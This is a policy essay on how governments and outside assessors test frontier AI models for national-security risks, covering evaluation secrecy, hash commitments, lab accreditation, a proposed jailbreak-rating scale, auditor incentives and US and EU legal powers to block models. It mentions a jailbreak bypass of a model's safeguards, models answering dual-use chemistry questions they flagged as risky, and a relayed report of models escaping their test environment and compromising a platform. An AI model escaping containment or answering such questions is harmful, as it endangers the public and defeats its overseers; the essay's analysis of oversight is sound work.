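The developer needs to see the evidence most urgently, because it can spot a mistake in the test or fix a flaw in the model. The agency could give the developer the transcripts of the worst results, the scoring rules and the threshold under a confidentiality agreement. An engineer might then notice that the model had found an answer online, or that the testers had used an unreleased setting. Anthropic had only verbal evidence when it lost Fable 5, so it could not properly check for mistakes or fix flaws that day.

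A company that is shown the test tasks could train its next model on them. To guard against that, the agency can disclose only a sample and use new tasks when it retests. Showing tasks only to the developer satisfies the developer, but everyone else still sees nothing. Rivals may suspect a private deal, particularly if both the company and the agency would prefer to keep a bad result from the public.

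In some tests, the agency also wants to hide its questions from the developer, and the developer doesn't want to hand over the model's weights. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a way to protect both. The two sides submitted their confidential material and approved the job. Software from OpenMined, a non-profit, then ran the questions on the model inside secure enclaves, sealed areas of a computer whose contents even its operator is not supposed to be able to read. Google DeepMind, the developer, could not see the questions or answers, and the testers, who included Singapore's AI safety institute, could not see the weights.

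The test used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. It ran on Google's cloud, so a suspicious agency would want to know how much the test's confidentiality depended on Google. CAISI's *Announcement* (2026) of a research agreement with OpenMined in March lists national security among the reasons for keeping a test's data, models or benchmarks confidential. The method could suit both agencies and developers, but the public would learn no more than it does now.

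### Fixing a threshold in advance without revealing it

A developer may accept that a threshold has to be secret and still worry that officials will move it after seeing the score. Cryptographers have a cheap remedy called a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope that everyone can see but nobody can open or swap. An agency would use it as follows:

1. Before the test, officials write a file containing the threshold, the scoring rules and the questions.
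2. They add a long random number, *r*, and put everything through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint.
3. They publish the fingerprint, with the date and the name or code number of the model.
4. After the test, they show the file and *r* to a judge, a congressional committee or the public. Anyone who has both can repeat the calculation and compare the fingerprints.

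With SHA-256, a hash function that NIST has adopted as a standard, the calculation is:

fingerprint = SHA-256(*r* followed by the file)

Changing one digit of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows how to make two files with the same fingerprint. Officials who commit to a threshold of 60 therefore can't later claim it was 55.

The random number *r* stops outsiders from guessing the file's contents. Suppose the file contained only a whole-number threshold from 0 to 100. Without *r*, anyone could calculate all 101 possible fingerprints and see which one matched. If *r* is 256 bits long, there are far too many combinations to try.

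Officials could also make a separate fingerprint for each question, which would let reviewers check a sample without seeing the whole test. If 20 of 200 questions are faulty, reviewers who open 20 at random have about an 89 percent chance of finding at least one faulty question. They should choose the sample after the agency has published the fingerprints, because an agency that knew the sample in advance could make sure those 20 questions were good. If the reviewers make the sampled questions public, the agency has to replace them.

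An agency could cheat by publishing five fingerprints for five different thresholds and later revealing whichever file suited it, so it should publish only one for each test. Even then, the method shows only that officials didn't change the file. They could still have chosen a foolish threshold or run the test badly.

Developers and their rivals would gain the most, because they could confirm that officials had fixed the threshold before seeing a model's score and had used the same one for every company. Researchers could check questions without seeing them all. Most of the public would have to take an expert's word for the mathematics. The threshold stays secret until someone opens the file, so a person outside the agency needs the right to demand its release by a set date. Publishing a fingerprint of the file gives away no secrets and the calculation takes less than a second, so officials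 who refuse to do it should have to explain why.

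## Shared standards and outside assessors

When two careful testers get different results from the same model, others can quote whichever result they prefer. Shared standards could prevent some of these disagreements, but people use "standard" to mean three different things.

A roadside breath test involves three kinds of standard. A measurement standard sets out how the officer takes the reading, such as waiting 15 minutes so that alcohol left in the driver's mouth doesn't distort it. An action threshold is the level at which the driver is breaking the law, which is 0.08 percent alcohol in the blood in most American states and 0.05 percent in Utah and much of Europe. A competence standard determines which machines and operators a court will trust. The legal limit is a political choice, so police in Utah and Nevada can use the same machine in the same way and charge different drivers.

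AI testers have some draft measurement standards but few clear thresholds. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable definition, so a tester can't show that a model has crossed them. A company that matched its best rival on every criterion would score 54 percent overall, three times the median, so some of the vagueness is avoidable. The scoring involved judgement, and companies may do more than they write down.

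### How laboratories come to trust each other

A town that sends its drinking water to a laboratory for a lead test usually knows nothing about the chemist, so it relies on the laboratory's accreditation, most often under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. The laboratory has to show that its staff are competent, that its method suits the purpose, and that it can trace its instruments' readings to recognised reference standards. It must also know the uncertainty in its results and protect its staff from commercial pressure. The standard doesn't set a limit for lead or specify how to measure it. An accreditation body sends specialists to watch the work and accredits the laboratory only for particular tests, so accreditation for lead in water doesn't cover bacteria in milk.

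Laboratories also take part in comparison rounds, known as proficiency tests. An organiser sends portions of the same sample to many laboratories without telling them the answer, and scores each reply:

z = (laboratory's result − accepted value) / standard deviation allowed for the test

Suppose the accepted value is 10.0 micrograms of lead per litre and the allowed standard deviation is 0.8. A laboratory that reports 12.6 gets a z-score of 3.25. Organisers usually treat a score between −2 and 2 as satisfactory and a score below −3 or above 3 as a failure that the laboratory must investigate.

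National-security testing of AI has no established comparison rounds, in which many testers examine the same model. NIST's new AITE platform instead has one tester compare many models. A comparison round might have explained why two official documents reported different scores for GLM-5.2 on the same hacking benchmark.

Copying the chemists' method exactly would cause trouble, because nobody can prepare a model with a known maximum hacking ability the way a chemist can prepare water with a known amount of lead. Suppose five teams test the same frozen model on the same 100 private tasks, and it solves 40, 41, 42, 43 and 61 of them. In a lead test, the last team would probably have made a mistake, but here it may be the only team that got the model to perform at its full ability, in which case the usual formula would fail the most competent tester. The organiser would have to read that team's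 transcripts, rule out cheating and, if the result was genuine, ask the other four teams what they had missed.

Safeguard tests are easier to compare because an organiser can know in advance what there is to find. A developer could plant ten weaknesses in a private copy of a model and give it to several teams. If one team finds eight and another finds two, officials learn how much to trust each team when it reports "no jailbreak found".

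A competence standard for assessors of AI models would also have to cover containment, because a model that escapes during testing can cause the harm the assessor was hired to assess. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* relays reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

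NIST already runs a programme that accredits laboratories, and it might be a suitable place to accredit AI testers. But CAISI is also part of NIST, so a private accreditation body could assess it instead, to avoid having one part of the agency judge another. The government's testers should also enter the same comparison rounds as everyone else.

Accreditation also has drawbacks. Small research groups may be unable to afford it, and some of the best findings come from people with no official role. A government could require accreditation for tests used to justify restrictions and still accept warnings from anyone. Amazon's researchers, for example, did not need accreditation to report the bypass in Fable 5.

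### Guidance on how to measure

In January 2026, NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmarks, AI 800-2. It covers, in order, choosing an objective and a suitable benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. The guide is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at developers, organisations that use AI, and outside evaluators. NIST took comments until the end of March but did not plan to publish them, so outsiders may not learn which changes developers asked for.

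A companion document, AI 800-3, covers the statistics. NIST tested its approach, which uses a generalised linear mixed model, on 22 frontier models and three public benchmarks. The method estimates each question's difficulty as well as each AI model's ability, which often gives a more precise margin of error. That would help two agencies decide whether a gap between their scores was real or due to chance. NIST's draft on uplift, published in November, is at an earlier stage.

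Other countries' testers are also working on shared methods. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first joint guidance from NAAIMES, a network of institutes in the United States, eight other countries and the European Union. The guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) leaves out several of the hardest subjects: how to build a test, how to interpret the results, and how to probe a model's safeguards. It also leaves out tests of agents, although many of its recommendations apply to them, and refers readers to other sources, including NIST's draft.

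Those omissions are sensible in a first document, because people can agree on how to report a score long before they agree on what it means. But the gaps matter a lot for national security, since testers of hacking ability usually let the model act as an agent, and the argument over Fable 5 was about its safeguards.

Some developers worry that standards will lock in bad methods. An international standard often takes about three years to write, and a hacking test can be obsolete within a year. ISO/IEC 17025 avoids this problem by setting rules for how laboratories choose, check and report tests, without specifying the tests. An AI standard could likewise require a tester to state the computing budget, the tools, the number of attempts and the margin of error, while letting the tasks change every few months.

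### DualChem

CAISSI has also started to build tests with private companies. In October 2026, Scale AI, which sells training data and testing services, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. It came from a research agreement Scale signed with CAISSI's predecessor in February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject, and its specialists advised on the scope and the types of question.

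DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing, making and purifying molecules. Chemists wrote the questions so that either an honest student or a poisoner might ask any of them. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that more than 30 models averaged about 50 percent and the best reached about 67 percent. In a separate comparison, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32 percent on their own and about 48 percent with a model's help.

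The models often identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The models' ratings of how dangerous a question was also agreed only weakly with the experts'. Developers may therefore need safeguards besides training a model to refuse.

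The 16-point gain is harder to interpret because Sehwag's announcement doesn't give the number of participants or a margin of error, or specify whether people in the unaided group could search the internet. The results are decent evidence that models contain useful chemistry knowledge, but they only weakly indicate how many more people could make a weapon, because answering questions is different from doing laboratory work.

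DualChem is a measurement tool that sets no threshold for action, so an official cannot determine from a score of 67 percent whether to delay a model. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government had to make the policy decisions, which is the right division of labour.

Scale's ownership is more awkward because Meta, which makes frontier models, bought 49 percent of the company in June 2025, four months after Scale signed the agreement. Scale keeps the questions private so that no model can train on them. There is no public evidence that Meta has seen the questions, but its rivals would reasonably want to know who has access. CAISI could resolve this concern by holding the questions itself or commissioning a second set from a company that no developer partly owns.

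### A scale for rating jailbreaks

When it announced Fable 5's return on 30 June 2026, Anthropic pointed out that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It proposed a scale, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. The scale rates each jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes the user beyond tools that are already widely available, including weaker AI models.
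- Breadth: how many different offensive tasks the same technique works for.
- Ease of weaponization: how little skill and effort someone needs to turn it into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique.

Anthropic called this a work in progress and promised more details. It specified its own response only for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one being used to cripple a power grid. For those, it said it would start deploying protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

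The June proposal had no rule for combining the four ratings, and the choice of rule can change which of two problems people deal with first. Suppose testers rate each criterion from 1 to 5. Finding A is a one-line trick, widely posted online, that gets a model to do one thing any free tool can already do. It scores 1, 1, 5 and 5. Finding B is a difficult technique known only to the specialist who found it, but it gives even experts much more power across many kinds of attack. It scores 5, 4, 1 and 1.

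| Rule for combining the scores | Finding A | Finding B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add all four | 12 | 11 | A |
| Multiply all four | 25 | 20 | A |
| Double the scores for capability gain and breadth, then add | 14 | 20 | B |
| Treat as minor if capability gain is 1, otherwise add | Minor | 11 | B |

Under either of the simplest rules, officials would deal with A before B, although A gives an attacker almost nothing. The result of multiplying also depends on how people number the scale. If the ratings ran from 0 to 4, both findings would contain a zero, so both products would be zero.

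Security teams have faced this problem with ordinary software flaws, which they often rate with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. In version 3.1, a flaw with no impact scores zero, however easy it is to exploit. The last rule in the table works similarly.

That rule still leaves a choice about where to set the cutoff. A trick that gives slight help to 100,000 people could do more or less damage than one that gives a lot of help to ten, depending on who those people are. A company that wants to keep its product online would probably set the cutoff higher than an official who would be blamed for an attack. Engineers can supply the ratings, but someone with public authority should choose the rule and publish it before a dispute begins.

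The ratings can also change at different speeds. If the specialist posts finding B online, its discoverability rises to 5 and its total to 15. If someone then writes a program that automates it, the total reaches 19. Finding A is already as easy and as well known as it can be, and its capability gain is already at the minimum. It would be reasonable to repair B first, while it is still obscure.

The scale would not have settled the argument over Fable 5, because Anthropic would have rated the capability gain as 1 and some officials would have chosen 5. But it would have shown both sides that they disagreed only about the capability gain, which they could check by trying the same tasks on other models. It would also help to test the scale by having companies, CAISSI and independent researchers separately rate the same 20 old jailbreaks. If their ratings for a criterion were far apart, its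 definition would need more work.

### Three kinds of outside assessor

An outside assessor is neither the developer nor the agency that decides what to do about the model. The main candidates are federally funded research centres, private auditing firms and non-profit evaluators.

The Federation of American Scientists favours assessment by research centres that non-profit organisations and universities run under long-term government contracts. It suggests four, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. They also already have secure buildings and specialist staff. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services for government use.

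These centres would be better protected from the companies than from the government. The Federation wants the defence department to choose the assessors, but that department includes the NSA, whose double role the plan is meant to check. The NSA also sponsors one of the four suggested centres, which is part of the Institute for Defense Analyses, so that centre could hardly be an outside check on the NSA's threshold. NIST or a congressional committee could choose the assessors instead, and the assessors could have the right to report their disagreements to Congress.

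Private firms could expand faster, because they can hire without waiting for Congress and can serve many customers. Mitch and colleagues compared several ways to make AI developers protect their models from theft. Two of these used third-party assessors: a FedRAMP-style approval for selling to the government, and a certification scheme run by the industry. They rated the first medium on both security and likely compliance, and the second medium-low on both. A regime backed by law, with government inspections, rated high on both but put the heaviest burden on companies. These ratings are informed judgements about theft, not dangerous abilities. They differ largely because some schemes put more pressure on developers to take part, and the quality of the auditor doesn't change that pressure.

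Non-profit evaluators often have the most experience with frontier models. Some also avoid the most obvious conflict of interest. METR, for example, says it has not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations. But non-profits still need a company's permission to see an unreleased model, and a company that can refuse access next time has influence over an evaluator even if it doesn't pay them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

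The three kinds of outside assessor could do different work. Research centres are the best choice for secret questions about weapons, and private firms for routine checks on every release. Non-profits could look for dangers that the official tests leave out, if the law or a contract guaranteed them access.

### The January proposal and the White House accord

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out a detailed plan for private auditing. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of unreleased models and how it makes safety decisions. A company could pass every test of its public product and still let someone steal a more dangerous model from its servers.

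The plan has four assurance levels that show how much an auditor had to take on trust. At level 1, the best that current practice achieves, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It requires more access to private information and less reliance on the company's word. At level 4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. Similar labels would be useful for government tests.

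Each finding would also list the conditions under which it holds and would expire when those conditions change. Under this rule, an auditor who approved Fable's safeguards in early June would have had to reassess them after Anthropic replaced a classifier later that month.

Several of the plan's contributors work for organisations that test AI or sell testing, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they could gain from a larger market. They also propose controls on that market, including a programme to accredit auditors and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Their model for this body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American companies' accounts.

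The White House has moved faster, but with less detail. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials discussed the accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that they set a January date for board reviews.

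The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. An early start gives auditors time to learn how a company works, but an auditor who already has a client has a reason to prefer standards that the client can meet. Vague standards would make this problem worse. If a company promises only that it "may consider" pausing a dangerous project, as Stelling and colleagues found in many safety policies, an auditor can never find that it broke the promise.

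Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a large loophole and asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit if the government required accreditation, but she is right to ask. A competence standard for auditors should exist before they are hired, or at least before anyone relies on their audits.

An audit of internal controls is also different from a national-security evaluation, because a company could follow all its procedures and still release a model that helps someone build a weapon. But auditors could make the government's tests more trustworthy by checking things its testers can't see. They could confirm that the company released the version CAISSI tested, that the safeguards are still on, and that nobody trained the next model on the test questions.

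### Whether an assessor can be impartial when the developer pays

Many people assume that auditors give the companies that pay them the results they want. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work for the company. Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to oversee auditors and barred them from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit.

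Better evidence comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant usually chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors rechecked some of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

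The experiment is strong evidence that paid private auditors can be honest under the right rules and that professional pride isn't enough to keep them honest. It can't show which rule had the most effect, because the researchers introduced several together. A smoke measurement is also easier to recheck than an assessment of a frontier model.

American encryption testing is a closer comparison. Companies that want to sell encryption products to the government choose and pay a private laboratory, accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, to test them. NIST and its Canadian partner then review the laboratory's report and decide whether to issue a certificate. The laboratory has a reason to please its customer, but it can't approve the product itself. The arrangement has lasted for decades, although companies have sometimes waited more than a year for the final review.

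Many encryption tests have a correct answer known in advance, so reviewers can often catch a careless laboratory. A search for jailbreaks has no such answer, so an auditor who barely tries can still give the developer a clean report. Having developers pay their auditors is therefore most dangerous in safeguard tests. Planted weaknesses would also help most in these tests. An agency could secretly add a few to the model before the audit, then ask any auditor who missed them all to explain why.

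The small number of frontier developers adds to the pressure on auditors to keep their clients. An accounting firm with 500 clients can lose one with little harm, but an AI auditor with three would lose a third of its business if one left. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts that make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

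A central fund like Gujarat's would suit AI well. Developers could pay into it according to their size, and a body outside both the companies and the agencies that judge their models could assign each developer an accredited auditor for a fixed term. A second auditor could repeat a random sample of the work. Developers would still pay for the audits, but none could reward or punish its own auditor. The White House could add these terms to the accord before the first contracts come up for renewal, although a company could still leave a voluntary agreement if it disliked its auditor.

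## Legal authority: voluntary testing and the power to block a model

No US federal statute sets out who may test a frontier model or what officials may do when one does badly. American testers rely on contracts and a presidential order, and UK AISI has no statutory powers either. UK AISI's findings are still taken seriously, because anyone can judge a published measurement without asking which law authorised it. But a decision to keep a model off the market binds a company that disagrees with it, so the company can reasonably ask who gave officials that power and what its limits are.

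### The case for asking instead of ordering

Voluntary testing can start quickly. CAISI announced agreements with three developers on a single day in May 2026, and it can revise its tests whenever the models change. A statute takes much longer to have any effect. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write rules for licensing outside assessors. It would give the largest developers up to a year after the first licence to hire one.

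Cooperation also gets testers tools and information they might not know to ask for. A developer that wants help finding flaws will share its best tools and the weak spots it already suspects. If a bad result can lead to a ban, the same developer has a reason to let its lawyers decide what the testers see.

A licensing power could also outlast the government that created it. An office set up to stop biological weapons could later delay a model because its answers annoyed the president, or because its maker was in a dispute with the Pentagon. The office might never have to refuse a licence, since a company with billions of dollars depending on a launch date would probably change the model at the first sign of an objection.

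The Fable 5 order weakens this last argument. Officials had no licensing law for AI, so they blocked two models using a law written for exports. Rep. Lieu's office, announcing a bill that would require developers to build in a way to shut their models down, said the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". Congress had never considered such a use, so it had written no limits for it.

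### The request to OpenAI

In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users, Semafor reported. OpenAI agreed, and GPT-5.6 spent two weeks in restricted release, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). Officials had not yet written the testing framework that Trump had ordered earlier that month, so neither side had a procedure to follow.

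Supporters of voluntary testing can argue that this went smoothly. Approved customers could use the model from the start, nobody went to court, and OpenAI's chief executive could complain about the arrangement publicly. The restriction also ended sooner than most formal appeals would have.

It is much less clear that OpenAI had a choice. That same month, the Commerce Department had forced its main competitor's best models offline. De Mooy thinks the companies probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying.

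American law already distinguishes requests from threats. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to drop it as a client. The Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade companies but may not coerce them into punishing someone's speech. That ruling might not cover the release of an AI model, but it is still useful to ask whether the company would reasonably expect to suffer if it declined. OpenAI had good reason to expect that, so its agreement is weak evidence that it thought the request was justified.

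Officials also treated the two companies differently, giving Anthropic a binding order backed by criminal penalties and OpenAI a request. The risks may have differed, but officials published no criteria that would let another developer predict whether it would get an order or a request. A statute couldn't guarantee equal treatment, but it would give developers a rule to cite when officials departed from it.

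### When the clock starts and who gets in early

De Mooy accepts that governments can reasonably review powerful models before release, as they have long done with other technologies with both civilian and military uses, but she objects to doing it without fixed rules. The June executive order allows up to 30 days of early access. In De Mooy's view, the GPT-5.6 episode showed that nobody had defined when that period starts, what would justify extending it, or what happens when it ends.

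Suppose a developer offers the government a model on 1 March, delivers a working copy on 10 March and replaces a safeguard on 25 March. The 30 days could end on 31 March, 9 April or 24 April, depending on which event starts the period, and a rival could launch between those dates.

De Mooy wants the developer to be free to release the model when the time for review runs out, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons. Every review would end in one of five decisions: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed delay to gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named law.

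If a model can be released by default once the testing deadline passes, the government bears the consequences of slow work, and it controls most of the pace. But the government's civilian testing office is so small that a dangerous model could reach the public because two people were ill. A developer could also use up the time by answering questions late. A statute could address both problems by pausing the deadline while the testers wait for something from the developer, and by allowing one short extension that a named official has to sign.

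The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which checks foreign purchases of American companies for security risks, has worked under deadlines for decades. President Ford created it by executive order in 1975, and Congress gave the president the power to block deals in 1988. The law now allows 45 days for a review, usually 45 more for an investigation, and 15 for the president to decide. Most companies can choose whether to notify the committee, and many do because the government rarely reopens a deal it has cleared. AI testing could similarly protect a cleared model from a sudden government order unless new evidence appeared.

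The committee's record also shows that deadlines can be extended and secrecy can be limited. When time runs short, companies often withdraw their filing and resubmit it, which restarts the review period. Much of the evidence is classified, but in 2014 a federal appeals court held that the government should have shown Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, the unclassified evidence against it and let it reply before ordering it to sell wind farms near a Navy training site. Anthropic had no such ruling to rely on when officials described the evidence against Fable 5 over the phone.

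De Mooy calls the list of organisations with early access the least examined part of the process. Roughly 100 had access when she wrote in August, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them. A bank on the list can use a new model to repair its software before criminals can use the model, while a smaller bank has to wait and may not know whom to ask. Congress could require the government to publish the criteria and let any organisation apply. The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires neither. It lets the Commerce Secretary restrict a model for "particular persons or categories of persons", but sets no criteria for who should keep access.

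### Three bills in Congress

In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and overridden state AI laws. By early December, three other proposals were further along. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

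| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Reps. Obernolte and Trahan | Sen. Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who tests | Licensed private assessors | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| When | At least every six months, and whenever the regulator asks | Before release | Before a company uses a model internally or releases it |
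| Who may block a model | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | The government, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary |

The MONITOR Act gives people who fear political misuse the most reason to worry. It requires approval before a model's release, so a hostile or overworked regulator could block the model by doing nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers can release a model unless the Secretary acts, and the Secretary must give written reasons for acting.

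The SAFE AI Act would best address the government's lack of expertise, because its evaluators would see models while companies were still building them. It also has the highest risk of regulatory capture. American bank regulators assign examiners permanently to the largest banks, and critics have long complained that some examiners come to think like bankers. Rotating the evaluators between companies would help reduce this risk.

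FRONTIER's private assessors would mainly check a company's safety practices, including how it monitors and reduces risks, which is closer to an audit than to a national-security evaluation. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need an assessor, so a smaller company with an equally dangerous model would not be regularly checked. Developers would have to publish redacted versions of their assessors' reports within 30 days, and the regulator could review any redaction that officials thought excessive.

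The emergency power would apply more broadly, to any company that has used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. De Mooy would use such a threshold only as a first screen. She sees its appeal, since developers can know before training whether they will cross it, but more efficient methods let them build equally capable models with less computing. The July text makes this problem worse by letting the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it.

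The SAFE AI Act would let the government do much more than respond to a bad test result. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of its research, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. A capability test can't determine how fast models should be allowed to improve.

The draft's timetable is also awkward because the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, while most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. In her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the emergency power as targeted at "a serious and immediate danger", and the announcement promises due process. But during those 18 months, officials might use that power without the safety standards meant to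 guide it. It would be better to publish interim standards first, even rough ones.

The July version of FRONTIER would have barred states from setting their own rules for developers on AI risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan has since revised the bill, and according to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three bills would now override stronger state laws. States could fill gaps that Congress left, but a developer might have to satisfy several sets of assessors for the same model.

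### How an emergency order would work

The July FRONTIER text sets out its emergency procedure in detail. The Secretary can act against an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include help with making a weapon and cyberattacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The procedure would run as follows:

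1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The company first gets notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. The company sees all the information behind the order, and the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports it.
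3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or 7 days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner.
4. To continue the restriction, the Secretary needs a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding each time.
5. The company can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington.

Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

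This procedure would have helped Anthropic in June by requiring Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to describe the conduct that created the danger, any fix that would remove it, and the conditions for lifting the order. Congress would have received a copy within three days, and Anthropic could have requested a hearing to see the evidence.

But the company might still have lost both models for just as long. If it took all 10 days to request a hearing, a decision could come as late as day 40. The hearing officer could be someone Lutnick had chosen. No court could review the order until it became final, except on constitutional grounds. The Secretary would have to publish the written reasons for lifting a provisional order early, but not the order itself. So the whole episode could have ended without a hearing decision or a ruling by a judge, and the public might never have read why the order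 was issued. Rasser's proposed 72-hour check would fill the biggest gap, and publishing provisional orders with redactions would fill another.

The bill might not have settled the main technical dispute either. Anthropic argued that other public models could do what Fable had done. One clause of the bill counts help with a weapon only if it is "not publicly available", which supports Anthropic. Another clause excludes information that people can already get, but only if it comes from a source "other than a foundation model", which supports the officials. The two sides would have had the same argument before a hearing officer, though that would still have been better than having it over the phone.

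The bill would also make its procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could not use export law for that purpose. But Lutnick's letter also cited possible use by foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could rely on that reason alone and claim that the bill did not apply. An informal request like the one to OpenAI is even harder to control. A company could ask a court to declare the request improper, but it is unlikely to sue if it is afraid to refuse.

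Developers also want a say in these limits. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. If a law takes away officials' improvised tools, it has to leave them an effective way to stop such a release.

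### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a company. If these are not enough to establish whether the company is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a "systemic risk", which covers serious harm to public health, safety or security across the EU, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The company must provide access, which can include source code.

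After an evaluation, the Commission can ask the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. The Act calls this a request, but unlike the White House's request to OpenAI, it has a published penalty for refusal: a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, the same as FRONTIER's maximum penalty for breaking one emergency order for 150 days.

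When the Commission demands access to a model, it has to give a legal basis, a purpose and reasons. Before it fines a company, it must share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission still investigates, judges and punishes, much as the NSA both helps set its threshold and applies it. But unlike with the NSA, a company can read the Commission's rules in advance and take the Commission to court.

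These powers would not transfer directly to American national-security testing. The Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so the Commission's powers are strongest after release, when an open-weight model can no longer be recalled. National security also remains the responsibility of the member states, which hold most of the relevant secrets. And the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of FRONTIER's threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state and foreign AI rules, warns that such seemingly small disagreements over definitions have often delayed legislation.

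### What a statute would leave unsolved

A good statute could fix most of the procedural faults of June 2026. It could name who decides, set when a review starts and ends, require officials to give reasons and show their evidence, and let a judge overrule them. It could also require published criteria for early access, though Congress would have to add that requirement to FRONTIER.

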